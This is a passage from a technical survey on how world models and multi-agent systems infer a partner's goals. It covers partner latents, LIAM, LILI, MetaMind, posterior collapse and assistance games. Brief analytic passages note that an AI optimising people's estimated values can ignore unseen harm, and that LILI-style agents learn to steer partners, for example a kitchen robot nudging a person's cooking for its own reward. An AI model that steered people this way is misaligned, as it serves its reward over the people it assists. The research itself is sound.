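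$$-\sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{b_{1:T}} P(b_{1:T} \mid \theta)\, \ln q(b_{1:T}) \;=\; -\sum_{b_{1:T}} P(b_{1:T})\, \ln q(b_{1:T})$$

where $P(b_{1:T})$ is the probability of the actions averaged over all partners. The penalty is lowest when $q$ equals that average, and the best prediction of the next action is then

$$q^*(b_{t+1} \mid b_{1:t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid b_{1:t})\; P(b_{t+1} \mid \theta, b_{1:t})$$

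The network never receives $\theta$, but its best prediction is an average over the possible partners, each weighted by their posterior probability. To make that prediction, its memory must hold everything about the past that affects the weights.

In the corridor example with $\beta = 1$, that is a single number, the person's steps right minus their steps left. If this difference is 2, the next step will be to the right with probability 0.87. A predictor that ignored earlier steps would assign probability 0.5 to each direction every time. Its log loss would be higher than that of a predictor given the goal by about 0.33 nats per step, or 3.3 nats after ten steps. The Bayesian predictor's total extra loss never exceeds $\ln(1/P(\theta))$, which is 0.69 nats here, however long the walk.

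The argument requires that partners in training have different goals. If they all want B, the sum has one term and the network has nothing to remember. The network's memory also has to reach back far enough to include the evidence. The difference between partners has to affect something the loss measures, which is why a model like MuZero can ignore much of what a person does. Ortega and colleagues also assume that the partner comes from the population the network trained on.

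When all of this holds, the predictions converge on the partner's true behaviour, but the posterior over partners may still not converge on the true partner. If two goals always lead to the same actions, the network can predict those actions without distinguishing the goals. The argument therefore supports only the claim that the network learns a summary of how this partner is likely to behave, which includes the goal only as far as it affects behaviour.

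Small networks get close to the Bayesian ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction tasks and on bandits, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The networks and the Bayesian solutions behaved alike, and one could approximately simulate the other's internal computation.

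World models may fall well short of representing other people's goals without being told to. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple physics tasks. LeWM learns without rewards by predicting its own future latents. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their latent predictions could go wrong within a few steps. With camera images as input, all three models lost track of a pole balanced on a cart within 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

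The same study used probes, small networks trained to read a stated property out of another network's internal state. In most conditions, the probes' error was 0–7% of a shuffled control's for positions and 3–22% for velocities. A model can read a position from one image but needs several to infer a velocity. A person's goal is probably harder still to recover, because inferring it may take minutes of evidence, but the study's tasks included no other actors, so it did not test this.

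### Cooks who work at different speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether an agent learns to model its partners without being told to, in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained an agent with an ordinary recurrent network to play the cooking game Overcooked, rewarding it for delivering soup, plus some early rewards for steps such as putting onions in the pot. Nothing in the network or the training objective referred to partners.

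Each partner could either prepare ingredients or serve soup, and had a separate speed for each job. The agent couldn't observe these speeds, but it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do. To use that action well, it had to work out which job the partner did faster. Across five kitchen layouts, this agent delivered more soup than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also assigned partners to their faster job more often.

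The researchers then recorded the agent's memory during episodes with 46 partners in the five layouts, using 20 random starting positions for each combination of partner and layout. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's two speeds from these recordings. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on, as expected if the memory accumulates evidence.

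For comparison, another recurrent agent met the same variety of partners but couldn't direct them. The researchers switched its partner's job halfway through each episode so that it could still observe both speeds. Probes recovered much less from this agent's memory than from the memory of the agent that could give directions, and also less than from the memory of the agent trained with a single partner.

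This fits the condition that a difference has to affect the training loss. If the agent can't reassign its partner, knowing the partner's speeds barely helps it make more soup. When the researchers made the agent itself faster, it also settled on a way of playing that ignored its partner. The agent's influence over its partner may matter less for a world model that reconstructs images, because such a model has to track the partner anyway, but this experiment didn't include one.

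The single-partner agent casts doubt on the claim that the probes detect a model of the partner. It had no reason to tell partners apart, yet probes could partly predict their speeds from its memory. A plausible explanation is that any memory of recent events, such as when the last soup went out, reflects the partner's speed as a side effect. The test was also easy. For each partner, the probes were trained on 16 of the 20 episodes and tested on the other 4, so every partner in the test had already appeared in training.

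The partner switches are better evidence because they link the agent's memory to its behaviour. In three layouts, the researchers waited until halfway through a 600-step episode, then replaced a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients with one who was fast at serving, without resetting the agent. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner to the other job. Its memory also came to resemble its memory from episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner. This agent had encountered such switches in about half of its training episodes.

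In a final experiment, the agent could see only its own square and what it was holding, while its partners acted at random to varying degrees. It delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. An agent can evidently get information about a partner from the results of the partner's work alone, though these scores don't show what the agent's memory contained.

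Mon-Williams and colleagues' probes recovered partners' ability but not their goals, because every partner wanted the same soup. Their agents also had no world model, because the network chose actions without predicting future observations. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper, complicates that description by proving that an accurate model of the environment can be extracted from any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The proof doesn't obviously cover an agent whose only goal is soup.

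### Goals inside predictors

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for representations of agents' goals in a six-layer transformer. They recorded agents visiting coloured cells on a small grid in a set order, and trained the transformer to predict each agent's next action and the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or goals. At any moment an agent was pursuing one of four subgoals, each a pair of colours. Linear probes identified the right subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. The probes also assigned a higher probability to the right subgoal as the agent moved. Some errors are unavoidable, since an agent's first steps often fit more than one subgoal.

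The researchers then froze the network and, for each subgoal, trained a small linear controller that changed the activations in the middle layers. Switching the controllers on in the right order made the network complete sequences longer than any in its training. The controllers were trained on labelled examples, so some of the skill may come from them rather than from the network. A version without labels had to learn both the controllers and when to switch between them. Its switches matched the agents' real changes of subgoal almost perfectly, but its control was weaker. In a second environment, with a simulated four-legged robot, inserting a "go to blue" code midway through a walk raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%.

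Predicting observations as well as actions helped the networks form usable subgoals. When the researchers gave observations very little weight, some networks failed to form them, though the researchers suspect a quirk of the environment was the cause. The result is mildly encouraging for world models, which predict observations by definition. However, each recording had only one actor, and the network learned to produce that actor's actions, whereas a kitchen robot has to separate the person's goal from its own.

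*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studied that separation in pairs of simple automata that respond to each other's outputs and have hidden states but no goals. The paper proves that an ideal observer of both agents' actions can keep a separate belief about each if their hidden states start out independent. Transformers trained to predict the joint sequence did the same, and linear probes recovered both beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers overwrote the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what a Bayesian observer would have predicted. This intervention did not work well for some other processes.

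Hiding one agent's actions undid the separation. In one test, the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions to track the pair instead of 8, because the two beliefs could no longer be separated, and the transformers' internal states also became more complex. A single-agent world model often has a similar problem, since it gets the person's actions only through the camera. If the camera misses some of them, the model may mix the person's goal with its representation of the rest of the kitchen.

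Probes of world models proper have mostly looked for physical properties. *StarWM* (2026) reports probes for colour, shape, size and position in the latent state of an RSSM. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found that video models trained to predict latents can distinguish pretend actions from real ones. They may do this from the visible result alone, without recognising intentions, because a glass stays empty when someone only pretends to pour.

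### Information that a planner doesn't use

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open-weight language models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, in repeated games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. Linear probes estimated the strategy more accurately from the models' internal states than the models did when asked. Yet the models often played as if they lacked this information, since the best response to the decoded strategy would have scored higher in about 95% of games. Shifting the internal state towards a different opponent strategy moved play closer to the intended target in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. The information therefore has some influence on play, but much less than it should.

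The probes also did worse at identifying what the opponent wanted. When two types of opponent differed in how often they chose each action, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When the types differed in their payoffs, accuracy sometimes fell close to chance. The second task is also harder because the model must work out how each type would play before it can compare them with the opponent's past actions. Inverse planning performs this step explicitly, but these models didn't do it reliably on their own.

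How a model encodes information also affects how well it supports planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared variants of LeWM on a block-pushing task. Probe scores for state and action differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$ between the variants, but planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The planner scored plans by how close their predicted end point was to the goal in latent space, and in some variants that distance ranked plans poorly even though a probe could recover the relevant facts. Likewise, the kitchen robot could have encoded the person's plan to make pasta and still loaded the colander.

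To connect the person's goal to the planner, a designer would first have to know which part of the latent state represents it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unsupervised learning can't guarantee that each underlying factor is represented separately without assumptions about the model and the data.

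Suppose a person's behaviour depends on two independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance: how hungry they are and how much of a hurry they are in. A model could store those two numbers, or it could rotate them by 45 degrees and store two mixtures of hunger and hurry. The mixtures are also independent and normally distributed, and a decoder that reverses the rotation produces exactly the same predictions, so more observations of the same kind would not favour either version.

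Ehrlich and colleagues' result shows how extra structure can help, since their transformers separated the two agents. But their theory also allows more than one way to divide the same behaviour between interacting agents, and we don't yet know which one a transformer will learn. A simpler remedy is to use known goals from a simulator as labels, either to fit a probe or to train a dedicated goal output, as in some later models.

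### When the robot has no matching concept

Labels help only if someone can say what the person values in terms that the model can represent. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values concern hidden variables in their own picture of the world, and that people often can't observe these variables. In his example, an AI asks someone to rank two possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a genocide in a country that the pictures don't show clearly. The person ranks the two about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. An explainer titled *the pointers problem distilled* points out that an AI that optimises such rankings serves people's estimates of what they value, and so ignores suffering that nobody sees.

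The variable may sometimes exist only in the person's picture of the world. Suppose the cook never uses the microwave, believing that it destroys the food's "vital energy". A robot can learn to predict this perfectly. But an accurate model of food has no variable for vital energy, so a probe can find only the avoidance. If the stove breaks, the robot can't predict whether the cook would rather have a nutritious microwaved meal or a cold one.

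One reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has also developed. It holds that very different learners arrive at similar concepts because the structure of the world makes the same summaries useful to all of them. Children offer some support, since they learn what a word refers to from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if they hadn't already divided up the world much as adults do. Kobayashi and colleagues' unlabelled controllers also learned the boundaries between subgoals that the designers had in mind, but in a world with only a few things to do.

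If the hypothesis is right, the impossibility result for unsupervised learning is less worrying in practice, because the world and the learner's design supply the missing assumptions. Someone would still have to find the concept inside the network and connect it to the planner. The hypothesis also helps little with vital energy, because nothing in the food corresponds to it.

Another reply is to infer the person's beliefs about the world along with their goal. ToMnet did this in a limited way when it predicted that an actor would head for an object's old location. A robot that represents the cook's belief about microwaves can at least describe what the cook wants in the cook's own terms. It must then decide what to do about a belief it takes to be false. One proposal is for the robot to rely on its own, better model only where the person would accept that the model captures what they care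 about. But the robot can't tell from a record of which appliance the cook used whether the cook would agree that vital energy was really about vitamins.

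## How is a world model built to represent other actors' goals?

A designer can explicitly reserve part of a world model for the partner's goal. This part is usually a short vector, the partner latent, which the network infers from what it has seen. What the vector encodes depends on the training signal. The obvious signal is the partner's true goal, but this is rarely available outside a simulator. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* takes its labels from the game itself, and AssistanceZero, a building assistant for Minecraft, also has a head for the person's goal. The designs below instead train the partner latent on the partner's next action, the partner's view of the scene, the agent's own rewards, or the agent's own goals.

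### A latent state split in two

Tomas Leroy-Stone's proposal in *Dreaming Of Others* is a fairly small change to the RSSM. It keeps the deterministic memory $h_t$ and divides the random part of the latent state:

$$z_t = \big[\, z_t^{\text{env}},\; z_t^{\text{team}} \,\big]$$

The image decoder reads only the environment part. A second decoder reads only the teammate part and outputs a probability for each action the teammate might take next. The model then updates its memory using both the agent's action and the teammate's. Unlike a single-agent model, it can therefore predict what would happen if the person took the colander separately from how likely they are to take it.

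Training adds one loss to Dreamer's usual ones. Writing $b$ for the teammate's action, it is the average over time of

$$-\sum_{b} \pi_t(b)\, \ln \hat\pi(b \mid z_t^{\text{team}}) \;+\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\, q(z_t^{\text{team}} \mid h_t) \,\|\, p(z_t^{\text{team}} \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the teammate's actual behaviour, and if the data show a single action, the first term is the log loss on that action. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises the teammate latent for moving away from the model's prediction from one step earlier. So the supervision comes from the teammate's observed next action, and no goal appears in the loss.

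The actor and critic read the memory and the teammate latent, and they learn from imagined rollouts that sample the teammate latent. If the latent correctly assigns a probability of 0.7 to pasta and 0.3 to soup, the imagined cook will fetch spaghetti and later want the colander in about 70 of 100 rollouts. A cook's goal normally lasts all evening, so a rollout should sample it once and keep it. The proposal samples a new value at every step, so the goal stays consistent only if the memory carries the first sample forward. Otherwise, the imagined cook might fetch the spaghetti and then start chopping vegetables for soup.

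Leroy-Stone is a proposal and reports no experiments. The planned tests start in simple particle worlds, to check whether the latent separates social from physical causes, then move to Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, and finally to Melting Pot, a collection of social games for many agents.

Until someone runs those tests, the losses are the best guide to what the model would learn, but they don't fully determine it. While the person is only filling the pot, the loss doesn't train the model to distinguish pasta from soup. When the person's arm is already stretched towards the shelf, the model can predict the next action very well without representing a goal. The person is also in the image, so the environment part has to record where they are and what they're holding, which is most of the evidence about what they want. Both parts could therefore store the goal, and the actor could ignore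 the teammate part because it can read the shared memory.

### Reconstructing the partner's side

The idea of encoding a partner from the agent's own history is older than this proposal. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), for agents that often can't see their partners. In training, a simulator records what the partner saw and did. A recurrent encoder $e$ gets only the agent's own observations and actions, and a decoder has to reconstruct the partner's side from the encoder's output:

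$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big( \|\hat x'(z_t) - x'_t\|^2 \;-\; \ln \hat\pi(b_t \mid z_t) \Big), \qquad z_t = e(x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})$$

Here $x'_t$ is the partner's observation and $H$ is the length of the episode. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the agent's policy takes $z_t$ and the agent's own observation as input. The agent's rewards are not used to train the encoder, so what $z_t$ contains depends entirely on this reconstruction.

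The researchers tested LIAM in three games with ten fixed partner policies each, without telling the agent which policy it was facing. In one game, each of two agents must go to the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other's colour, so they have to inform each other through messages. In another, two agents gather food on a grid, and some items need both of them. In the third, the agent is prey chased by three predators.

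In all three games, LIAM's scores were closer to those of an agent that could always see the partner's observations and actions than to those of a recurrent agent with no partner model. In the colour game, its latent identified the agent's own colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps. For example, at step 7 of one episode, an agent whose true colour was red had settled on blue and was heading for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages, and the partner's reactions led it to correct the mistake.

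One variant's decoder predicted only the agent's own next observation and action, which is close to what an ordinary world model does. This variant scored lowest of all in the colour game, the only game where the researchers compared variants. VariBad, an existing method that learns to predict the agent's own observations and rewards, also did worse than LIAM. The argument that good prediction requires a summary of the partner is about the best possible predictor, and these results suggest that data from the partner's side help real networks a lot.

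Such data are easy to get in a simulator. For the cook, collecting them would require something like a head-mounted camera during training and a record of every action. Even then, the latent would encode what the cook sees and does, and would represent the goal only where that helps encode them.

### Strategies that change between meetings

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, used no data from the partner's side at all. Their method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), is for an agent that meets the same partner repeatedly. The partner keeps one strategy throughout a meeting and may change it before the next. An encoder reads the agent's record $\tau^{i-1}$ of the previous meeting and outputs eight numbers, $z^i$, that stand for the partner's strategy in the coming one. Training maximises

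$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \ln p\big(s^i_{t+1},\, r^i_t \mid s^i_t,\, a^i_t,\, z^i\big), \qquad z^i = e(\tau^{i-1})$$

where $s$ and $r$ are the agent's own states and rewards. The partner's strategy can enter $z^i$ only through its effects on the agent. The encoder also learns from the critic's errors, which pushes it further towards whatever matters for the agent's reward.

The main test was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked. A standard reinforcement learning agent with no latent representation of its partner learned to guard one side and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. A simpler version of LILI also blocked 29 of 40 shots from one expert human, though the full version was too brittle to play against people.

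This seems to conflict with the LIAM result, where predicting the agent's own future worked worst. The likely explanation is that the striker's aim almost entirely determines whether the defender gets a reward, so the decoder can't predict the reward without it. The weak variant of LIAM didn't predict rewards.

The simpler version maximises reward in each meeting separately. The full version, LILI, maximises reward across meetings, and its encoder has learned how the partner's next strategy depends on the current meeting. It can therefore learn to steer the partner, even though its objective contains no term for influencing the partner. When the defender got a bonus for blocks on the left, the striker aimed left 41% of the time against LILI, but aimed in all three directions equally often against the simpler version. In a simulated game, the agent had to reach a hidden target, which moved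 clockwise round a circle if the agent finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. LILI alternated between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target near its own starting point. A kitchen robot trained the same way could learn which of its habits lead the person to cook meals that leave more dishes to load.

As Xie and colleagues note, LILI learns to influence the partner without recovering the partner's reward function. The striker always tried to score but changed where it aimed. LILI's latent therefore represents a strategy, which helps with defending but wouldn't reveal that the striker had started trying to lose.

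### Inference by analogy with oneself

An agent already knows its own goals, so it doesn't need labels for them. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to train a model that infers goals from actions, and then apply the model to other agents. They extend TD-MPC2 by adding a goal vector $g$ as an input to the encoder, the dynamics, and the reward and value heads. As the agent pursues a goal, it stores its actions together with the goal and latent states that led to them.

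Two inverse networks learn to work backwards from the actions:

$$\hat g_t = \Psi(a_{<t},\, \hat g_{t-1}), \qquad \hat \ell_t = \Omega(a_t,\, \hat g_t)$$

$\Psi$ estimates the goal from past actions and its own previous estimate, and $\Omega$ estimates the latent state in which the agent took an action. Wang and colleagues call this latent state a belief, although it is a single vector and not a probability distribution. Training reduces the squared distance between these estimates and the agent's true goal and latent state.

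The next step is a check. The agent feeds the estimates into its own policy and compares the result with what it actually did:

$$\sum_t \big\| \pi(\hat \ell_t, \hat g_t) - a_t \big\|^2$$

A goal that wouldn't have led the agent to act this way produces a large error. This check is similar to inverse planning, but with a trained policy in place of the planner. The paper's claim that the check makes the inference identifiable from behaviour is too strong, because the check only rules out explanations that don't fit the action, and more than one may remain. For example, filling the pot is consistent with making either pasta or soup.

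The agent then runs the same two inverse networks on its teammates' actions to estimate each teammate's goal and latent state. It can use these estimates with its own dynamics model and policy to predict what they will do next. Wang and colleagues train a transformer to combine the estimates into one vector that matches the agent's own next latent state, and the planner uses that vector. The inverse networks first learn from the agent acting alone, so all they learn about goals comes from the agent's own goals.

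*Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2025) applies the same analogy to perception. A simulated robot follows a person through a small grid world. To estimate what the person can see, the robot simulates moving to the person's position and checks what its own world model would represent from there. This assumes that the person senses and moves much as the robot does. The robot estimates what the person knows but doesn't infer where they want to go.

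For language models, the analogy can be even closer, because two agents can be copies of the same network. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict ten vectors taken from its partner's hidden states while the partner reasons. The agent can interpret these vectors only because both run the same model during training. In Overcooked, this training raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7, about half the gain from telling the agent its partner's actual intention and next action, which gave a score of 117.7. Training the agent to describe the partner's reasoning in words raised the score only to 97.6. The agent also worked well with partners it had never trained with, including the much stronger GPT-5.4, where it scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model. However, this training target isn't available for a human partner, because nobody can record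 a person's thoughts as a network's hidden states.

### When the analogy finds the right goal

Wang and colleagues also prove that the analogy works under a certain condition. Suppose the agent has a list of possible goals and has watched a partner for $H$ steps. For each goal $g$, it infers the partner's latent state from each action, moves its own model forward one step, and predicts the partner's next action. It collects the prediction errors into a vector $\Phi(g)$ and picks the goal with the smallest total error $\|\Phi(g)\|$.

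Whether this is the true goal $g^*$ depends on two quantities. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between $\Phi(g^*)$ and the error vector of any other goal. The mismatch $\delta$ measures how differently the agent and the partner would think and act if both had the goal $g^*$. It combines differences in their policies, dynamics models and latent states. By the theorem, the agent finds the true goal if $\delta < \gamma/2$.

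The reasoning is short. The mismatch is the only source of error for the true goal, so $\|\Phi(g^*)\| \le \delta$. For any other goal, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\Phi(g)\| \;\ge\; \|\Phi(g) - \Phi(g^*)\| - \|\Phi(g^*)\| \;\ge\; \gamma - \delta \;>\; \delta$$

With a margin of 1 and a mismatch of 0.4, the error is at most 0.4 for the true goal and at least 0.6 for every other goal. With a mismatch of 0.6, the error could be 0.6 for the true goal and only 0.4 for a wrong one.

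While the person is only filling the pot, the margin between pasta and soup is zero, so the condition fails even for a partner identical to the robot. The margin widens when the person reaches for the colander. Mismatch arises when, for example, the person drains pasta using the pot lid but the robot would have used a colander. The robot can't check whether the condition holds, because $\delta$ depends on the partner's internal workings and on the true goal, which the robot is trying to infer.

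A second theorem gives a sufficient observation time. Let $\rho$ be the smallest distance between the vectors for any two goals, and suppose that every stretch of $m$ steps carries at least an amount $\mu$ of information about the goal. Then it is enough to watch for

$$H \;\ge\; 1 + m\big(\lfloor L \rfloor + 1\big), \qquad L = \left(\frac{4\,\delta}{\rho\sqrt{\mu}}\right)^{2}$$

The paper concludes that the agent only needs more time to infer the goals of a partner who differs more from it. However, $\delta$ accumulates over the steps. If the partner differs by the same amount at every step, both $\delta$ and the margin that the proof guarantees grow with the square root of the number of steps, so watching for longer brings the condition no closer to being met. Watching for longer helps with a partner who occasionally does something odd, but the theorem doesn't show that it helps with one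 who always does things differently.

### Winning battles in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent with a limited view controls each unit. They compared it with DCWMC and MARIE, two other multi-agent world models. DCWMC is decentralised like MetaMind, but its agents send each other messages. MARIE pools information from all the agents during training.

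MetaMind won more often than DCWMC on all 13 maps and more often than MARIE on nine. In a battle of three units against five, MetaMind won 80.4% of the time, MARIE 72.4% and DCWMC 46.1%. The differences between MetaMind and MARIE were mostly smaller than the spread between runs. Keeping up with MARIE is still a good result for a method that doesn't pool the agents' information.

MetaMind's lead over MARIE was much larger when a teammate changed. The researchers trained a population of agents for each map, took a team that had finished training together, and replaced one member with an agent from the population. Averaged over eight maps, MetaMind's median win rate was 62.7%, against 25.9% for MARIE. MetaMind also did better in its weaker pairings, with a 25th-percentile win rate of 59.4%, against 23.0% for MARIE. It adapted its inverse network to the newcomer using a short record of the newcomer's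 actions, so the experiment tests quick adaptation more than immediate understanding.

It is hard to tell from these results whether MetaMind identified anyone's goal. The paper's appendix lists the number of goal categories for 12 of the maps, and nine of those have only one. On the other three, the number of goals equals the number of unit types. Every agent has the same goal on the nine maps, so MetaMind's advantage there must come from something other than inferring goals, perhaps better predictions of what teammates are about to do. The paper doesn't test this by removing the inverse networks. The closest thing to a measurement of goal inference is the average number of steps MetaMind needed to identify a goal, which was 5.3 for models trained on one map and 12.3 for a model trained on all of them. The paper doesn't report how often the identified goal was correct.

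All the agents were also artificial. The replacement teammate came from the same population and had learned the same map, so it was probably about as similar to the agent as an unfamiliar partner can be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MetaMind assumes a shared task and a known list of goals, and that it may not work as well with opponents or unlisted goals.

### How partner latents go wrong

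A partner latent can fail unnoticed because the rest of the model may still predict well. One common failure is that the model ignores the latent. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes this failure, called posterior collapse, in variational autoencoders, which compress data into a random latent and reconstruct the data from it. The latent's distribution becomes the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. An RSSM trains its random latent in a similar way and can have the same problem.

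The corridor example, where knowing the person's goal lowers the prediction loss by about 0.33 nats per step, shows why training can favour collapse. Suppose the KL penalty has a weight of 1 and compares the latent with a fixed prior at every step. Storing the goal then adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the penalty each time, about twice the reduction in prediction loss, so the total loss is lowest when the latent stores nothing. In Leroy-Stone's loss, the prior can depend on the previous step, so a goal that stays the same adds 0.69 nats only once. By the third step, the total reduction in prediction loss is larger than that penalty.

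LIAM provides some evidence that this matters in practice. A variational version scored lower than the plain encoder, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to an overly restrictive KL penalty. Changing the penalty's weight brought no important benefit over the plain encoder.

Collapse can also be partial, with the latent describing one actor and leaving out the others. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2021), in *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling*, found this in models that predict the paths of cars. During training, the encoder sees the car's future path, which already contains everything needed to reconstruct it. Information about how the car responds to its neighbours therefore adds little to the reconstruction, and the KL penalty discourages encoding it. Weakening the penalty may only let the encoder copy more of the path. At test time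 the future path isn't available, and the model hasn't learned to use the neighbours.

To measure how much the model uses information about surrounding vehicles, the researchers used a type of attention that can give a neighbour a weight of exactly zero. On the Argoverse driving dataset, the plain model gave nonzero weight to 1.3% of surrounding vehicles. Letting the prior depend on the scene didn't help by itself, and the share fell to 0.4%. They then added a second prediction task in which the model wasn't given the future path, and the share rose to 28.5%. The average error in a car's final position fell from 4.17 to 3.52 metres.

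On unfamiliar roads in a second dataset, one run of the improved model collapsed anyway and had a final error of 3.39 metres, compared with 2.70 for a run that didn't collapse. The changes didn't improve predictions for pedestrians, probably because the earlier movements of other pedestrians don't help much in predicting where someone will walk next. An RSSM has a similar shortcut. Its encoder receives the current image, so it can record that the person is holding spaghetti even if the model never learned to predict it.

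In another failure, the partner latent also encodes facts about the environment. LIAM's latent is meant to describe both the partner's policy and the environment as the partner perceives it. When Papoudakis and colleagues plotted the latents from the colour game, episodes with the same partner formed several separate clusters. They suggest that the clusters reflect such things as the agent's colour or the message sent. This does no harm while the policy reads the whole vector, but it becomes a problem if a designer wants to extract the partner's goal and use it in a different environment. If the partner has no effect on what the agent observes, the encoder can't tell partners apart and learns an average over all possible partners.

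Separating the sources of change more carefully may help. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a head that learns the changes that don't depend on the agent's action, which improved both prediction and control on three benchmarks. But in a kitchen, this head would mostly group the person's movements with the boiling water.

The third failure is the hardest to detect, because the latent contains information about the partner but not about their current goal. Suppose two flatmates cook equally often. One makes pasta nine times out of ten and the other makes soup nine times out of ten. Without any information, the expected log loss for predicting tonight's dish is 0.69 nats. A latent that records only who is cooking lowers the loss to 0.33 nats. This drop is more than half of the possible reduction, even though the latent doesn't represent tonight's goal. A robot that relies on this latent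 will still prepare for pasta when the pasta cook is making soup.

LIAM and LILI are both vulnerable to this problem because their partners differ in policy or strategy, and neither loss distinguishes a goal from a habit. Papoudakis and colleagues trained one baseline purely to recognise which of the ten policies it was facing. It scored close to LIAM in the colour game, where partners used clearly different messages, but it couldn't tell the partners apart in the other two games and scored lower there.

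A designer can look for habits by changing the situation so that habit and goal predict different actions, for example by emptying the pasta jar. In a related check, Sivakumaran and colleagues compared vectors from the partner's real situation with vectors from altered versions that had a different kitchen layout or a hostile intention. The vectors from the real situation made the partner's actual reasoning easier to predict. This suggests that the vectors reflect the partner's particular situation, although the check doesn't isolate the goal.

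### How similar do partners have to be?

Each design works with new partners only if they resemble something the model already knows. The designs differ mainly in what that is.

| Design | What trains the partner latent | What a new partner has to resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate-conditioned RSSM | The partner's next action | Partners in the training data |
| LIAM | The partner's observations and actions | The fixed set of training policies |
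| LILI | The agent's own next states and rewards | The same partner, changing strategy in the same way as before |
| MetaMind | The agent's own goals and latent states | The agent itself |

The first two approaches don't require the partner to resemble the agent. A cook who drains pasta with the lid causes no difficulty if the training data include people who do that. But someone has to collect or simulate enough different cooks, and the loss doesn't constrain what the model infers about kinds of cook missing from the data. LILI needs less variety but more regularity, because its encoder learns how one partner's strategy follows from the last meeting. Xie and colleagues found that it could tolerate considerable noise in that relationship, but a flatmate who takes over the cooking may follow an entirely different rule.

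MetaMind does not need a collection of partners, which is useful when data about people are scarce, but the agent must have pursued the partner's goal itself, or a very similar one. Suppose the kitchen robot has only been trained to load the dishwasher. Its inverse networks were never trained on the goal of making pasta, so they would have to attribute the person's behaviour to a goal from the robot's own training. If the person reached for the colander, the networks might infer that the person wants to put it in the dishwasher. Training the robot to cook in simulation would add the missing goals, but a robot that can hold a hot pot without a cloth would still plan differently from a person who needs one.

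## How does an agent plan when the person's goal is uncertain?

If a robot gives pasta a probability of 0.7 and always plans for pasta, it would be wrong on three evenings in ten. How much that matters depends on the action. Putting salt on the counter does no harm if the person is making soup, but emptying the pot into a colander ruins the dish. To compare such actions, the robot needs to score each one under each possible goal and weight each score by the probability it gives that goal.

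### A game with one shared reward

The robot in the original kitchen earned points for loading the dishwasher, regardless of what the person wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the robot's own reward with the person's. Researchers now usually call this setup an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward $R(s,a,b;g)$, where $a$ is the robot's action and $b$ is the person's, but only the person knows the goal $g$.

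The game starts with a state and a goal drawn from a prior that both players know. At each step both players act, and both see the actions and the new state. The reward counts towards the robot's total, but the robot can base its choices only on the states and actions it has seen. The best pair of policies maximises

$$J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_{\text{robot}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, b_t; g)\Big]$$

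Someone who makes coffee every morning reveals a desire for coffee. In an assistance game, the robot is rewarded when that person gets coffee, whereas a robot that copied the person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

Now suppose the robot has a fixed model of the person, $\pi(b \mid s,g)$, such as the Boltzmann formula. The person then becomes part of the environment, like the boiling water, except that their behaviour depends on a hidden variable:

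$$p(s', g' \mid s, g, a) = \mathbb{1}[g' = g]\, \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s,g)\; p(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

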